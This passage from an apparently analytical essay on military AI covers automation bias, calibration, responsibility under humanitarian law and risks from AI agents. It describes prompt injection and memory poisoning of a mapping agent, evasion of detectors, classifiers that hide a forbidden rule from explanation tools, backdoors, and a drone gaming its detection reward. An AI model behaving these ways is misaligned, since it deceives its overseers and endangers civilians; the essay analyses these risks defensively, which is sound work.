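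Experiments isolate the effect better. For *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues gave people control of a simulated armed drone. Participants glimpsed a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of them again without its mark and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer. The researchers had told them the robot could be wrong, and its advice was in fact random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it.

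The participants were not military operators, and they saw each image so briefly that they had reason to doubt their own memory. But an analyst with a blurred picture of a truck has similar reason for doubt. Warning participants about the robot's errors did not protect them, so a caution in a military manual may not be enough to prevent automation bias.

Experience with AI seems to help people judge when to trust it, though not steadily. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore increase operators' trust in AI without improving their judgement.

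Puscas reports several ideas for keeping operators alert, such as giving them objects to search for or building systems that can signal "I do not know". The most promising is to give people a real part in the task, because nobody can watch an uneventful screen attentively for hours, however good the interface. The policy brief *Trust by Design?* (2025) instead redefines trust as "assured reliance", based on clear claims, evidence and accountability. Under this definition, trust depends on the quality of the evidence, which anyone can measure, rather than on the operator's feelings.

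### Can anyone measure predictability?

Holland Michel, Spazian and colleagues wrote in 2021 that predictability and understandability are "not static or universally measurable qualities". This does not fit easily with Holland Michel's 2020 study, which includes standard metrics among its five avenues for action.

Part of the doubt is justified. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* notes that a small change in input can produce a chaotic change in output, and that usually no formal theory guarantees a model's behaviour. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that even rigorously tested weapons may behave unpredictably in real conditions. No single number could describe how a drone will behave in every place and against every enemy.

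An army can measure technical predictability for one drone, one task and one set of conditions without a universal number. Suppose a drone misidentified 4% of vehicles in testing, and checks on 500 of its identifications in the field found an error rate of 9%. The margin of error on the field figure is about 2.5 percentage points, so performance has clearly worsened. These checks are difficult because the army has to find out what all 500 vehicles really were.

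Operational predictability can be measured in a similar way. Trainers can stop a simulated mission at random moments, ask operators what the drone will do next, and count how often they are right. If operators do better with a new display, it has probably helped them understand the drone. The result would apply only to those operators and missions, which is consistent with Holland Michel's point that understanding varies from person to person. The outputs of language models are notoriously variable, but *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) holds that thorough evaluation can reduce even this problem.

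*Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) raises a more basic objection. It asks what "predictability" requires and says that focusing on it is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes, since governments set the requirements for their weapons. A perfectly predictable weapon can indeed carry out an atrocity, but predictability still matters because a government with good intentions needs to know what its weapon will do.

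### Uncertainty estimates

Researchers have developed several methods that could warn an operator during a mission. One is to make the model's scores meaningful. A model is calibrated if, among all the images to which it gives a score of 0.9, it is right about 90% of the time. Researchers often sort predictions into groups by score and compute the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − score_b|,

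where n_b is the number of predictions in group b, N is the total, and accuracy_b and score_b are the group's accuracy and average score. If a model gives 100 images an average score of 0.9 and gets 75 right, the error for that group is 0.15.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of the time were often overconfident, and that a simple adjustment fixed most of this on familiar data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested many methods and found that calibration got worse as the data became less like the training data. This makes a system's confidence scores least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, when a commander most needs them. Of the methods tested, combining several separately trained models held up best.

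With conformal prediction, the drone reports a set of labels, such as "truck or ambulance", instead of a single one. The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. This guarantee holds for almost any model, but only if the new images come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the method up. It is also an average, so the sets could contain the right answer for nearly every truck and miss it for most ambulances.

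An attacker can target a model's uncertainty estimates. Galil and El-Yaniv showed in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) that small changes to images can make a model more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The attack doesn't change any of the answers, so someone who monitored only the model's accuracy would not notice it.

### Out-of-distribution detection

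Another approach is to flag inputs that do not resemble the training data. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each image is and raises a warning when the score exceeds a threshold. If a drone was trained in summer, the detector could flag the first snowy images and prompt the operator to check them. This directly addresses covariate shift and would be valuable on many flights.

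Out-of-distribution detection does not measure error. The model may classify an unfamiliar image, such as a snowy truck, correctly, or get an ordinary image wrong. If the whole campaign takes place in winter, the detector may flag everything, and the operator will soon ignore it. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) proved that no detector can learn to recognise every kind of unfamiliar data, though detection is possible under narrower assumptions.

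Methods for detecting adversarial examples have a poor record against deliberate attackers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten methods they examined by designing attacks that took the detector into account. Newer detectors may do better, but a test is informative only if the attackers know about the detector and try to evade it.

### Explanations

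Explanation methods are meant to show why a model gave a certain output. Puscas distinguishes explanations produced after the event from transparency, which shows what a system is doing in real time. Operators need transparency during an attack, while explanations after the event are more useful to investigators and trainers. Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that explanations are generally more useful to the designers of military AI than to the people who deploy it, and may give users a false sense of security.

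A common method is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original's outputs and is easier to read. The surrogate might show that the drone labels a vehicle "truck" mainly because of its wheels and square cargo bed. Marijan (2025) points out in *Through a Glass, Darkly* that surrogates are only approximations, and cites scholars who call the result "ersatz understanding".

People can also manipulate explanations. For *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that made decisions based on race, then hid this from two popular explanation tools. The tools feed a model many slightly altered inputs and measure how the output changes. These inputs look artificial, so the classifiers could detect them and switch to a rule that ignored race. A dishonest supplier could in principle hide a forbidden rule in a military model in the same way.

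Many kinds of deception can work without attacking these methods. When a drone photographs a convincing wooden decoy of a truck, the calibrated score for "truck" may be 0.95, the detector may not flag the image, and the explanation may correctly identify the wheels and cargo bed as the features behind the score. All three describe how the model responded to the picture, and it responded as its designers intended.

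## Human control and responsibility for unforeseen failures

A machine cannot be held responsible if bad data lead a weapon to kill civilians. States in the GGE affirmed in 2019 that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons. But people are usually held responsible for harm they could have foreseen, and UNIDIR's researchers describe failures that nobody can foresee in detail. Holland Michel asked in Popular Science how anyone could "enshrine that accountability" when a weapon has failure points that existing tests could not have revealed.

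### The responsibility paradox

Spazian and colleagues, drawing on *Known Unknowns*, call this the "known unknowns" paradox. It runs as follows:

1. An army tests and reviews a weapon, and finds no specific reason to expect a particular data failure.
2. Its personnel therefore have no duty to prepare for that failure on a mission.
3. If the failure then kills civilians, nobody is reasonably to blame for having ignored the risk.
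4. Yet everyone involved knew that all autonomous systems fail at some point.
5. That knowledge may itself be a ground for anticipating harm, even though nobody knew when or how it would happen.

Suppose an armed drone mistakes a school bus with a reflective stripe for a missile launcher, and no tester had thought of the stripe. Training the model on striped buses would have prevented the accident, but nobody could have known to do it. Keeping the drone away from roads that school buses use would also have prevented it, along with many other accidents nobody had imagined. An army can limit where a weapon operates without knowing how it will fail. The second step is therefore true of precautions against a particular failure but not of precautions against failure in general, and this distinction removes much of the paradox.

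The remaining problem is mostly one of criminal law. A war crimes conviction requires proof of a guilty state of mind, and a general awareness that machines fail would rarely be enough. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) reports that a number of experts in UNIDIR's exercises on human control expected new difficulties in assigning criminal liability for the errors of autonomous systems. A state can be responsible for what its forces do even when no individual has committed a crime, but somebody still has to show that the attack broke a rule.

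### What the law requires people to foresee

Three rules of the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids them to attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is not protected (Brehm 2019, *Targeting people*). They must also choose means and targets that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.

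All three depend on foreseeability, because nobody can aim a weapon or weigh its effects without some idea of what it will do. The ICRC (2021) traces the risks of autonomous weapons to the difficulty of anticipating and limiting their effects. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023), states agree that users must be able to foresee how an autonomous weapon will operate and what effects it will have, so that they can limit those effects. The law prohibits a weapon whose design prevents this.

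States have not agreed which technical features would make a weapon unlawful, and the law sets no minimum accuracy for recognising targets. Lawyers at a workshop described in a SIPRI report also disagreed about what counts as a "specific military objective". The term traditionally meant one person or object that the attacker had identified. Some of the lawyers thought it could also cover a class of objects, such as tanks, which would allow an army to send a drone after any tank in a valley. Most thought that machines would recognise tanks more reliably than bridges, since a tank is always military while a bridge may be a target only while an army is using it. A model cannot tell from a bridge's appearance alone who has been using it.

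If failures were literally "unforeseeable", as Holland Michel describes them, no user could limit the effects of an autonomous weapon, and critics could argue under these rules that every such weapon is unlawful by nature. The narrower claim, that people can foresee the type of failure but not what will trigger it or when, leaves room for lawful use under tight limits.

### The comparison with ordinary weapons

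Ordinary weapons also fail unpredictably. Armies may lawfully use artillery even though nobody knows which shell will fall short. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, notes that the law requires the best effort to follow its rules and spare civilians, not perfect systems.

This reply works when an army knows how often a weapon fails and how far the harm can reach. If 2% of shells fall up to 300 metres short, a commander can avoid firing when there are houses in that strip, or can count the expected harm when judging proportionality. A commander can use test results for a drone in much the same way. If it has flown 1,000 test missions without a dangerous misidentification, the true rate of such errors in those conditions is probably below 0.3%.

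The figure does not predict what will happen in snow conditions that were not tested, or against an enemy who paints patterns on vehicles. The two weapons also fail differently. A faulty shell usually lands somewhere along the line of fire, whereas a drone that misidentifies a bus can hit it precisely, anywhere within range. The comparison with ordinary weapons therefore supports autonomous weapons that stay in a confined area and in conditions like those of their tests, but gives little support to others.

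A fair comparison would also include human mistakes. If a drone hits the wrong target in 1% of strikes and a frightened gun crew does so in 3%, using the drone may be the more careful choice. The experts in UNIDIR's exercises did not settle how to weigh a machine's malfunctions against human error with an equivalent conventional weapon, or even how to measure the two on the same scale.

### A role spread over many people

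UNIDIR's studies treat human control as a process rather than a single decision at the moment of firing. Spazian and colleagues describe a chain that includes political leaders, developers, commanders, advisers and operators, and that often begins long before an attack. Data failures fit this account because several people can contribute to one. For example, a contractor might mislabel an ambulance during development, a tester might not test the system in smoke, a planner might send a drone trained on summer data over snow, and an operator might approve a strike based on the resulting label. Any of the four could have prevented the strike, and the operator probably knew least about the fault.

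After an attack, investigators have to find out why the system behaved as it did and whether the people in charge had reasonably anticipated its effects and taken reasonable steps to avoid undue harm.

What someone can foresee depends partly on their place in the chain of command. Suppose that 0.5% of a munition's strikes go wrong for reasons that nobody can identify beforehand. An officer who orders one strike can reasonably expect it to go well, but a general who approves 1,000 should expect about five to go wrong. Knowing that some strikes will fail is therefore a stronger reason to hold senior officials responsible than to blame the operator.

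When several people share responsibility, each can blame another. Spazian and colleagues accept that responsibility for preventing unintended harm does not necessarily rest with one actor. They also warn that a duty to understand complex weapons and anticipate their behaviour may burden users more than conventional weapons do. The heavier burden seems justified for an army that chose the weapon, but harsh for a soldier who had no say in the choice.

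### Why a human-machine team is not enough

UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) concluded that teams of people and machines, in which each does what it is best at, would not prevent unintended harm on their own. Some experts hope to manage unforeseen failures with such teams.

The study builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. Tight coupling means there is no slack between parts, so a fault in one directly affects the next. People in such systems can misunderstand a failure even when they have the evidence. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators did not believe some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could behave.

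According to research that UNIDIR cites, automation is most likely to surprise its users under three conditions: it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives them little feedback. A drone that continues its mission after losing its radio link is, almost by definition, acting without an immediately preceding instruction and giving little feedback, and distribution shift makes gaps in its users' understanding likely. Adding a backup may not help, because each extra part can interact with the others in ways that nobody sees.

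UNIDIR feared that designers and operators would become "designated scapegoats" for systems they could not reasonably understand or control. It placed the main responsibility on policy makers, who decide what weapons an army may develop and use. Among other measures, it suggested a ban or moratorium until states agreed how to prevent accidents and verify safety, with the burden of proof on whoever wanted to introduce the weapons, but it considered this unlikely to happen.

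The evidence for the study's main finding comes from power plants, spacecraft and airliners, not from autonomous weapons, and some of it supports human involvement. The study describes a rival theory that well-run organizations can operate hazardous technology very safely, citing aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers, who have fewer accidents than one would expect. It also notes that individuals' intuition and initiative have more than once prevented the use of nuclear weapons. The history supports the claim that having a person in the system does not guarantee safety, but it would not justify removing the person.

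### What the table-top exercises support

In their original report on the table-top exercises, Persi Paoli and colleagues reject full autonomy outright, whereas Spazian and colleagues' later summary adds the words "in all likelihood". But the original rejection is narrower than the summary's, covering only systems that carry out every step without any form of human control or supervision.

The experts considered four imaginary situations in a land war between two states. The target was fixed or mobile, with or without people in it, in a known or unknown place, and the risk to civilians was high or low. For each step of the attack, they chose among four levels of control:

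- direct control, with no autonomy;
- "in the loop", where a person has to validate specific actions;
- "on the loop", where a person supervises and can intervene;
- "off the loop", where the system acts without supervision.

Their preferences varied by step and profession:

| Step | What the experts tended to prefer |
|---|---|
| Finding and tracking the target | The most autonomy, though lawyers wanted a person to validate actions where the risk to civilians was higher |
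| Final checks on risk and law | Where the risk was higher, direct control for lawyers, while technical and military experts also accepted validation by a person |
| Attacking | The strictest control in most situations |
| Assessing the result | No common view, with military experts the most open to autonomy |

However, when the target's location was known and there was little or no risk to civilians, the experts divided almost equally among all four levels of human involvement for the attack step, including no supervision. Persi Paoli and colleagues also report that no consensus emerged, and that the scores were meant to start discussion, not to provide statistics. Few participants chose either direct control or no supervision throughout. The exercises therefore support having some human involvement at some stage more than they support any rule about the moment of attack.

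The exercises also left out most of the stages at which data faults arise. After a trial run, the organisers focused on the tactical steps of a mission, which they compared to the tip of an iceberg, and set aside development, legal review and testing. They assumed that technology would improve only gradually over the next five to ten years. The military experts also seem optimistic in seeing no incentive for armed forces to use a weapon they do not understand, since the report acknowledges that reckless actors might put unreliable AI into critical roles to gain an advantage.

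### How much can a person catch?

The best argument that data failures call for human control is that people and models make different mistakes. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, take their title from an experiment in which slight changes to a picture of a bus made a model label it an ostrich. A person would not confuse the two, so Amoroso et al. want a human operator to act as a "fail-safe".

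This works only when the person sees something the model has missed:

| Failure | Could a person who checks the picture notice? |
|---|---|
| A crafted pattern makes a bus register as a tank | Usually, because it still looks like a bus |
| Poisoned training labels make ambulances targets | Usually |
| Dust or blur hides the details | Sometimes, and the person can hold fire |
| A wooden truck stands in for a real one | Rarely, if it is well made |
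| A false navigation signal shifts the position | Not from the picture alone |
| An old record lists a school as a barracks | Only if something in the picture shows that it is a school |

Suppose a model proposes 100 wrong targets. Forty come from kinds of fault that an attentive analyst catches 80% of the time, and 60 from kinds the analyst catches 10% of the time. The analyst stops 38 of the 100 strikes (32 + 6). If haste and automation bias halve both rates, the analyst stops 19. These figures are invented, but they show that the value of human approval depends on which kinds of failure are common.

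Amoroso and colleagues acknowledge that when a weapon can only advise a person and cannot fire, its advice is still open to attack. They describe an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a truck so that a model still labelled it correctly but explained the label entirely by the cloudy sky behind it. An operator who relied on that explanation might reject a correct label. Human approval is worth having against failures that are obvious to people, but the argument for it is much weaker against decoys, false positions and bad records.

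### Approving each strike and setting limits in advance

Human control can also mean that people restrict a weapon before they launch it. The ICRC's proposals, as Amoroso and colleagues summarize them, include limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. They also include supervision by people who can intervene and switch the weapon off. The ICRC would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people.

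An operator who approves a strike relies on the sensors at the last moment, when the enemy may be deceiving them. A planner who sets limits the day before can use other evidence, such as maps, witnesses and earlier flights. Those limits can also remain in force when jamming cuts the radio link. In the exercises, the lawyers who accepted validation or a veto assumed that operators could always communicate with the weapon. Some military experts valued a weapon that can keep operating without a link, while others feared that commanders would no longer know what it was doing or be able to stop it.

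Some limits on a weapon depend on the same data that the weapon uses. A drone programmed to attack only tanks will still attack a bus that it misidentifies as a tank. Holland Michel made a similar point to Popular Science about weapons meant to target only other machines: if incomplete data about a building lead one to target people, "you're back to square one". A boundary on the map can also fail if the drone relies on satellite navigation to stay inside it, because a false position can lead the drone across. Limits set by a small fuel tank, a short timer or a single warhead are harder to defeat with false data.

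Physical limits on place, time and number can't respond to events after launch. If refugees enter an area that was empty when the planner approved it, only a person who is still watching, or a system that recognises them, can stop the attack. The limits also make the drone less effective militarily, since the enemy may move its trucks into the places the drone must avoid. An army would do well to use both limits and human approval, but the evidence on data failures supports the limits more strongly than it supports having a person approve every strike.

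### When an enemy redirects the weapon

Suppose an army's automatic gun guards a base near a village. At the market, the enemy hands out bags with a pattern that the gun's model classifies as a rifle, and the gun fires on the shoppers. The army owned the gun and switched it on, but the enemy caused it to fire at civilians. Kwik, who uses a similar example, warns that each side could call the other the attacker and deny responsibility. The attacker has the strictest duties to verify targets and weigh civilian harm, so if neither side accepts that role, those duties might not be carried out.

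The law generally permits deception in war. If deception makes a bomb miss, the side that dropped it is still the attacker, but a hacker who takes full control of a drone becomes the attacker. Using a pattern to change one of an autonomous system's decisions falls somewhere between these two cases.

Kwik proposes a test based on foreseeable harm. The deceiver becomes the attacker if they meant the weapon to cause violence, or if they could reasonably foresee that it would. The results depend on the aim:

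| Aim of the deception | Is the deceiver an attacker? |
|---|---|
| Make the weapon fire on its owner's forces | Yes |
| Make it fire on civilians | Yes, and the attack is unlawful |
| Make it waste its fire on anything else | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make it less accurate in general | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Hide from it | Usually not |

Under this test, an act can count as an attack even if the deceiver doesn't know who will suffer, as long as harm to somebody or something is foreseeable. A person who poisons training data often cannot know when or where the army will use the model, so poisoning is less likely to count. A backdoor is the most likely to count, because whoever shows its trigger to a working weapon chooses the time and place.

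The Oslo Manual, a non-binding statement of the law that a group of experts published in 2020, is narrower. Under the manual, a deceiver who intends indiscriminate strikes takes on the attacker's duties, but one who only foresees them does not. The latter may still violate the general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. The lawyer William Boothby similarly regards redirecting violence away from its intended target as a "parry", because the defender is not trying to use the weapon as their own.

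The practical difference is greatest for proportionality. Suppose a defender expects a crafted pattern to draw fire onto a few inhabited houses. On the narrower view, the defender doesn't have to weigh that harm against the military gain, though other duties still apply. Kwik argues that the defender must weigh it, because the weapon's owner often cannot detect such a pattern before it takes effect, and the duty should fall on the side that knows about it. This argument is persuasive for the bags in the market but harder to apply to soldiers under fire who hang up a pattern without knowing how the enemy's model works. Kwik concedes that the necessary degree of certainty is difficult to specify. The responsibility paradox also applies to the deceiver, who may know that the weapon will hit something without knowing what.

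Under either view, the owner must still monitor its weapons, intervene when they endanger civilians, and make them resistant to deception, though Kwik limits the last duty to deceptions that are foreseeable and identifiable. An army that recklessly approved a model built from unsafe data would be easier to fault than one that took every reasonable step and still missed a sophisticated backdoor.

### The later consultations

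Between November 2024 and March 2025, UNIDIR held consultations in The Hague, Brasília, Pretoria and Singapore with government-affiliated experts and selected scholars to find out how far governments agree on these questions. The meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This probably encouraged frankness, but also means nobody can hold a government to what its expert said. In its account of the project, UNIDIR acknowledges continuing uncertainty about how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons.

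For the same project, UNIDIR also prepared a background paper on the published views of states and experts. All of these views accepted that humanitarian law applies, but they differed in form and content, and some rules had received little attention. States and experts who proposed measures to protect civilians often did not say whether a legal rule required them. This omission matters for unforeseen failures. If a government limits a drone to 30 minutes of flight because it believes the duty of precaution requires that limit, a longer flight may be a violation for which somebody has to answer, but if the limit is only good practice, the government can drop it without breaking any law.

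## Decision-support systems, language models and AI agents

Armed forces also use AI decision-support systems to sort intelligence, forecast what an enemy may do or draft plans. People then decide whether to act on the output. Bad advice from such a system can lead to the same wrongful strike as a faulty autonomous weapon, but the GGE's mandate covers only autonomous weapons.

UNIDIR took up military AI beyond autonomous weapons before states did. Its 2023 report, in which Puscas catalogued AI's risks to international security, was meant as groundwork for confidence-building measures. UN talks dealt only with autonomous weapons until late 2024, when a General Assembly resolution extended them to military AI in general, according to a UNIDIR summary reposted by TRANSCEND Media Service as *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The Secretary-General then published a first report on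 military AI, and the Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026, as SIPRI records.

### The 2023 catalogue

One of the catalogue's two clusters covers faults in the technology and in how people use it, and the other covers the harm AI can do to relations between states.

| Cluster | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Safety | Unintended failures, such as brittleness and badly specified tasks |
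| Technology | Cybersecurity | Deliberate attacks on confidentiality, integrity or availability |
| Technology | Human–machine interaction | Automation bias and badly calibrated trust |
| Global security | Miscalculation | Errors in intelligence or forecasts that mislead decisions about force |
| Global security | Escalation | A conflict that grows, by intention or by accident |
| Global security | Proliferation | The spread of weapons, and of AI software that others can adapt |

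Puscas classifies data failures by whether somebody caused them deliberately. Distribution shift and accidental data corruption are safety issues, while data poisoning and evasion are integrity attacks. The 2021 list of data issues groups them by symptom and does not make this distinction. Puscas accepts that the categories overlap and points out that attackers can exploit accidental faults.

Confidentiality attacks extract information about a model. An attacker can copy the model or work out whether a particular record was in its training data. Availability attacks slow a system down or stop it. A "sponge" attack, for example, feeds a neural network inputs that make it use as much energy as possible. If a drone has to identify a vehicle in a fraction of a second, a correct label that arrives late is of little use.

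The 2023 report classifies stickers on a stop sign as evasion, whereas the 2019 primer called them poisoning. The 2023 report is still not entirely consistent. It describes a car that would "learn" to misread the altered sign, although evasion does not change what a model has learned. In another scenario, an intruder changes the "enemy" and "non-enemy" labels in a dataset. A footnote treats this as an altered input, but changing training labels is poisoning by the report's own definitions.

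The most useful addition is task specification, which means telling a system exactly what it should do. Puscas imagines a target-recognition system that earns a reward for every military truck it detects. The system learns to circle a small area and detect the same truck repeatedly. The images are sharp and correctly labelled, but a commander who reads "40 detections" will expect a convoy rather than one truck. This failure doesn't fit any of the four data issues in the 2021 list.

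### From a technical fault to a crisis

Puscas connects the two clusters with short scenarios. In one, a surveillance drone near a contested border navigates partly by camera, as a defence against jamming and spoofing of its satellite signal. The vision system fails over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and houses, and the drone strays into the neighbouring country at a time of high tension. The neighbour may take this for a provocation or an attack and respond with force.

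In another scenario, the altered labels cause an armed drone searching for a military convoy to classify civilian buses as military vehicles. It sends alerts with a high confidence score, and operators in a hurry approve the strikes. Puscas adds that the possible involvement of a saboteur can deepen mistrust and make it harder to end the fighting. A government that blames tampered data will have trouble proving it, and a government that bombed the buses deliberately could make the same claim.

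Both scenarios are worse if software finishes in seconds a task that used to take hours, because officials then have less time to discover that an incident was an accident before the other side reacts.

These scenarios are plausible, but each depends on a government reacting badly, and governments can also respond to a stray drone with a diplomatic protest. The report quotes a US definition of risk that combines an event's likelihood with the severity of its consequences, but it estimates neither for its own categories and expressly leaves setting priorities for later. The catalogue is therefore a good checklist of what could go wrong, but it is little help to a ministry that has money to fix only two or three of the items.

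### When the output is advice

Holland Michel's example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as empty of civilians involved one machine and the soldiers who relied on it. In a headquarters full of software, the same error could travel much further:

1. The drone's model misses a group of people sheltering under trees.
2. A database records the area as empty, with the date but without the pictures.
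3. A language model drafts the morning intelligence summary and writes that no civilians are present.
4. A planning tool takes its estimate of civilian harm from the database and ranks an artillery strike there as the safest of three options.
5. A commander reads the summary, checks the database, looks at the ranking and approves the strike.

Only the drone made a mistake. Every later system handled its input correctly. The commander checked, but the three sources agreed because they all repeated the drone's mistake.

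Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose that the commander begins with no opinion about whether the area is empty, and that each source is right 80% of the time. If three independent sources all report it empty, the probability that they are right is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 98.5%.

If all three depend on the same drone flight, the probability that the area is clear of civilians is still only 80%. The commander believes there is a 1.5% chance of civilians in the area when the real figure is 20%, about 13 times as high. People on intelligence staffs have the same problem with rumours. One remedy is to link every statement to the observation behind it. Software could do this more reliably than people, but only if the army asks for it when it buys the system.

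Decision-support systems have an advantage over autonomous weapons because people have time to check the advice, for example by sending another drone or telephoning someone in the village. Armies may lose this advantage if they speed up decisions. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* criticises a military planning project intended to let commanders make critical decisions at "machine speed". A commander who has to keep up with the software will mostly see its conclusions, and automation bias makes the commander more likely to accept them unchecked.

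A false forecast can also cause the event it predicts. Puscas lists forecasting tools under miscalculation, and a hypothetical case shows how they could lead to escalation. A tool wrongly predicts an attack, so the army moves troops to the border. The neighbour sees them and moves its own. The tool then receives satellite pictures of the neighbour's troops and raises its estimate of the risk of attack. Cleaning the data would no longer help at this point, because the pictures are accurate.

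### Language models as analysts

*Large Language Models and International Security* (Puscas, 2024) describes three defence uses for language models: planning and decision support, intelligence, and training and wargaming. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates which token is most likely to come next. It first learns general patterns from vast amounts of text, and developers then fine-tune it on smaller, selected datasets. Often they also ask people to rank its answers, train a second model to predict those rankings, and use the second model's scores to adjust the first.

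An army that collects a few thousand images of trucks can record where each came from, but it cannot do this for the training data of a commercial language model. One open collection of training text that Puscas cites contains 30 trillion tokens, and the exact make-up of most such collections is largely unknown because they are so big. They also contain much less text in some languages than in others. A model that summarises English reports well may therefore do badly on intercepted messages in a language that was rare in its training data, which is another form of distribution shift.

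A hostile annotator can also poison a model by ranking harmful answers highly, which steers the model towards them. Puscas reports that some studies found this ranking stage harder to poison than others, but considered the research too limited in 2024 to compare the stages.

Language models can also "hallucinate", meaning that they produce false statements, even when every document they received was accurate. For example, a summary may include a bridge that no report mentioned. The 2021 list does not cover this error, because nothing was wrong with the data the model received. But once somebody saves the summary in a database, the bridge becomes incorrect data for every system that reads it.

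### How false content reaches a running agent

A chatbot's answer does nothing until a person uses it, whereas an agent can act. Suppose that a headquarters assigns an agent to keep its map of a valley up to date. The agent works in a loop:

1. It reads new material, such as drone logs, messages and local social media.
2. Its language model decides what to do next.
3. It calls a tool, meaning another program such as a search engine or a map editor, and reads the result.
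4. It saves notes in a memory that it can consult tomorrow.

Much of what a language model reads comes from strangers, some of whom may be the enemy. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction. This can work because the model receives both its task and the material it reads as tokens, and it relies on training rather than a fixed barrier to tell them apart. In direct injection, the attacker is the user. Indirect injection targets the user through an instruction that a third party has hidden in something the system will process. Puscas described researchers hiding such instructions in images and sound clips in 2023, and Digital Watch's *AI agents face growing prompt injection risks* reports hidden instructions in emails and websites.

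An enemy could target the map agent by posting an ordinary complaint about road closures and adding, in white letters on a white background, an instruction for any software that reads it to mark the village as evacuated. A human analyst would see only the complaint. If the agent follows the instruction, it edits the map. If it also saves a note that the villagers have left, the error remains after the post is gone. This is memory poisoning, which Digital Watch's *AI agents can act unpredictably without proper guidance* lists with tool misuse among the security risks of agents. A second agent that plans artillery fire may then use the altered map without having read the post.

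An enemy can also use ordinary deception and falsely post that the villagers have left, which a human analyst might believe too. Comparing the post with a fresh drone picture helps against both false claims and injected instructions, but an enemy can also inject an instruction to skip the comparison.

Filters that look for hidden instructions help, but an attacker can easily try many times. If a filter and the model's own training together stop 99% of attempts, and an enemy posts 100 versions that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Versions of the same trick tend to fail together, so the real chance could be lower. It is still better to assume that a patient attacker will eventually succeed, and to limit the damage. Digital Watch reports that engineers are doing this, for instance by requiring the user's approval before an agent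 sends out sensitive data. The map agent could be allowed to suggest changes to civilian areas but not to make them. A second AI could also monitor the first, although the same trick might work on both if they read the same post.

According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States similarly advise organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to withhold broad access to sensitive data. They name defence among the areas of concern. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* adds that agents are hard to test because they may reach a result by a different route from the one tested. Letting an agent edit the map that a headquarters' gunners use would go against most of this advice.

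### Two papers from Geneva

UNIDIR published Lopez Conte's *Agentic AI and International Security* (2026) on 5 November. It examines what agents can do, the risks they pose to international peace and security, and how governance could strengthen safeguards. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a foundation that the Swiss government supports, had covered similar topics in April in Rickli and Knappe's *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026).

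Rickli and Knappe distinguish autonomy, the power to act and decide independently, from agency, which is a matter of degree. Agency increases with the complexity of the goal and the surroundings, and with the ability to adapt and to carry out a task without help. An old air-defence gun that fires at incoming missiles is autonomous but has very little agency. The map agent has more agency but carries no weapon, which explains why a debate about autonomous weapons can leave out agents altogether.

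They also divide an agent into four modules, which perceive, think, act and learn. This division helps trace false content: the hidden line enters through perception, the thinking module plans around it, the action module writes it into the map, and the learning module keeps it. UNIDIR's *From intelligence to agency* (2025), which announced a discussion for UN delegates, told policymakers that the crucial point was the systems' ability to act independently and interact, and that the technical architecture mattered less. That advice is sensible for a delegate deciding whether agents need rules at all, but less helpful for deciding what the rules should require, because an agent without lasting memory cannot carry a planted note from one task to the next, and one without a map editor cannot spread it.

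The Geneva Centre's paper separates risks that agents amplify from risks specific to agents. It covers both in about five pages, compared with 15 on commercial and military uses. Its judgement that agents had "turned out to be rather limited in their effectiveness" quickly became outdated, at least for software work, where agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Its advice to deal with the risks before armies deploy agents at scale is therefore more urgent now.

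### Which of the older categories still fit

| Older category | Does it fit agents? |
|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Yes. An agent can meet documents and tools unlike any in its tests |
| Task specification | Yes, and more steps give an agent more ways to meet a goal in letter only |
| Availability attacks | Yes |
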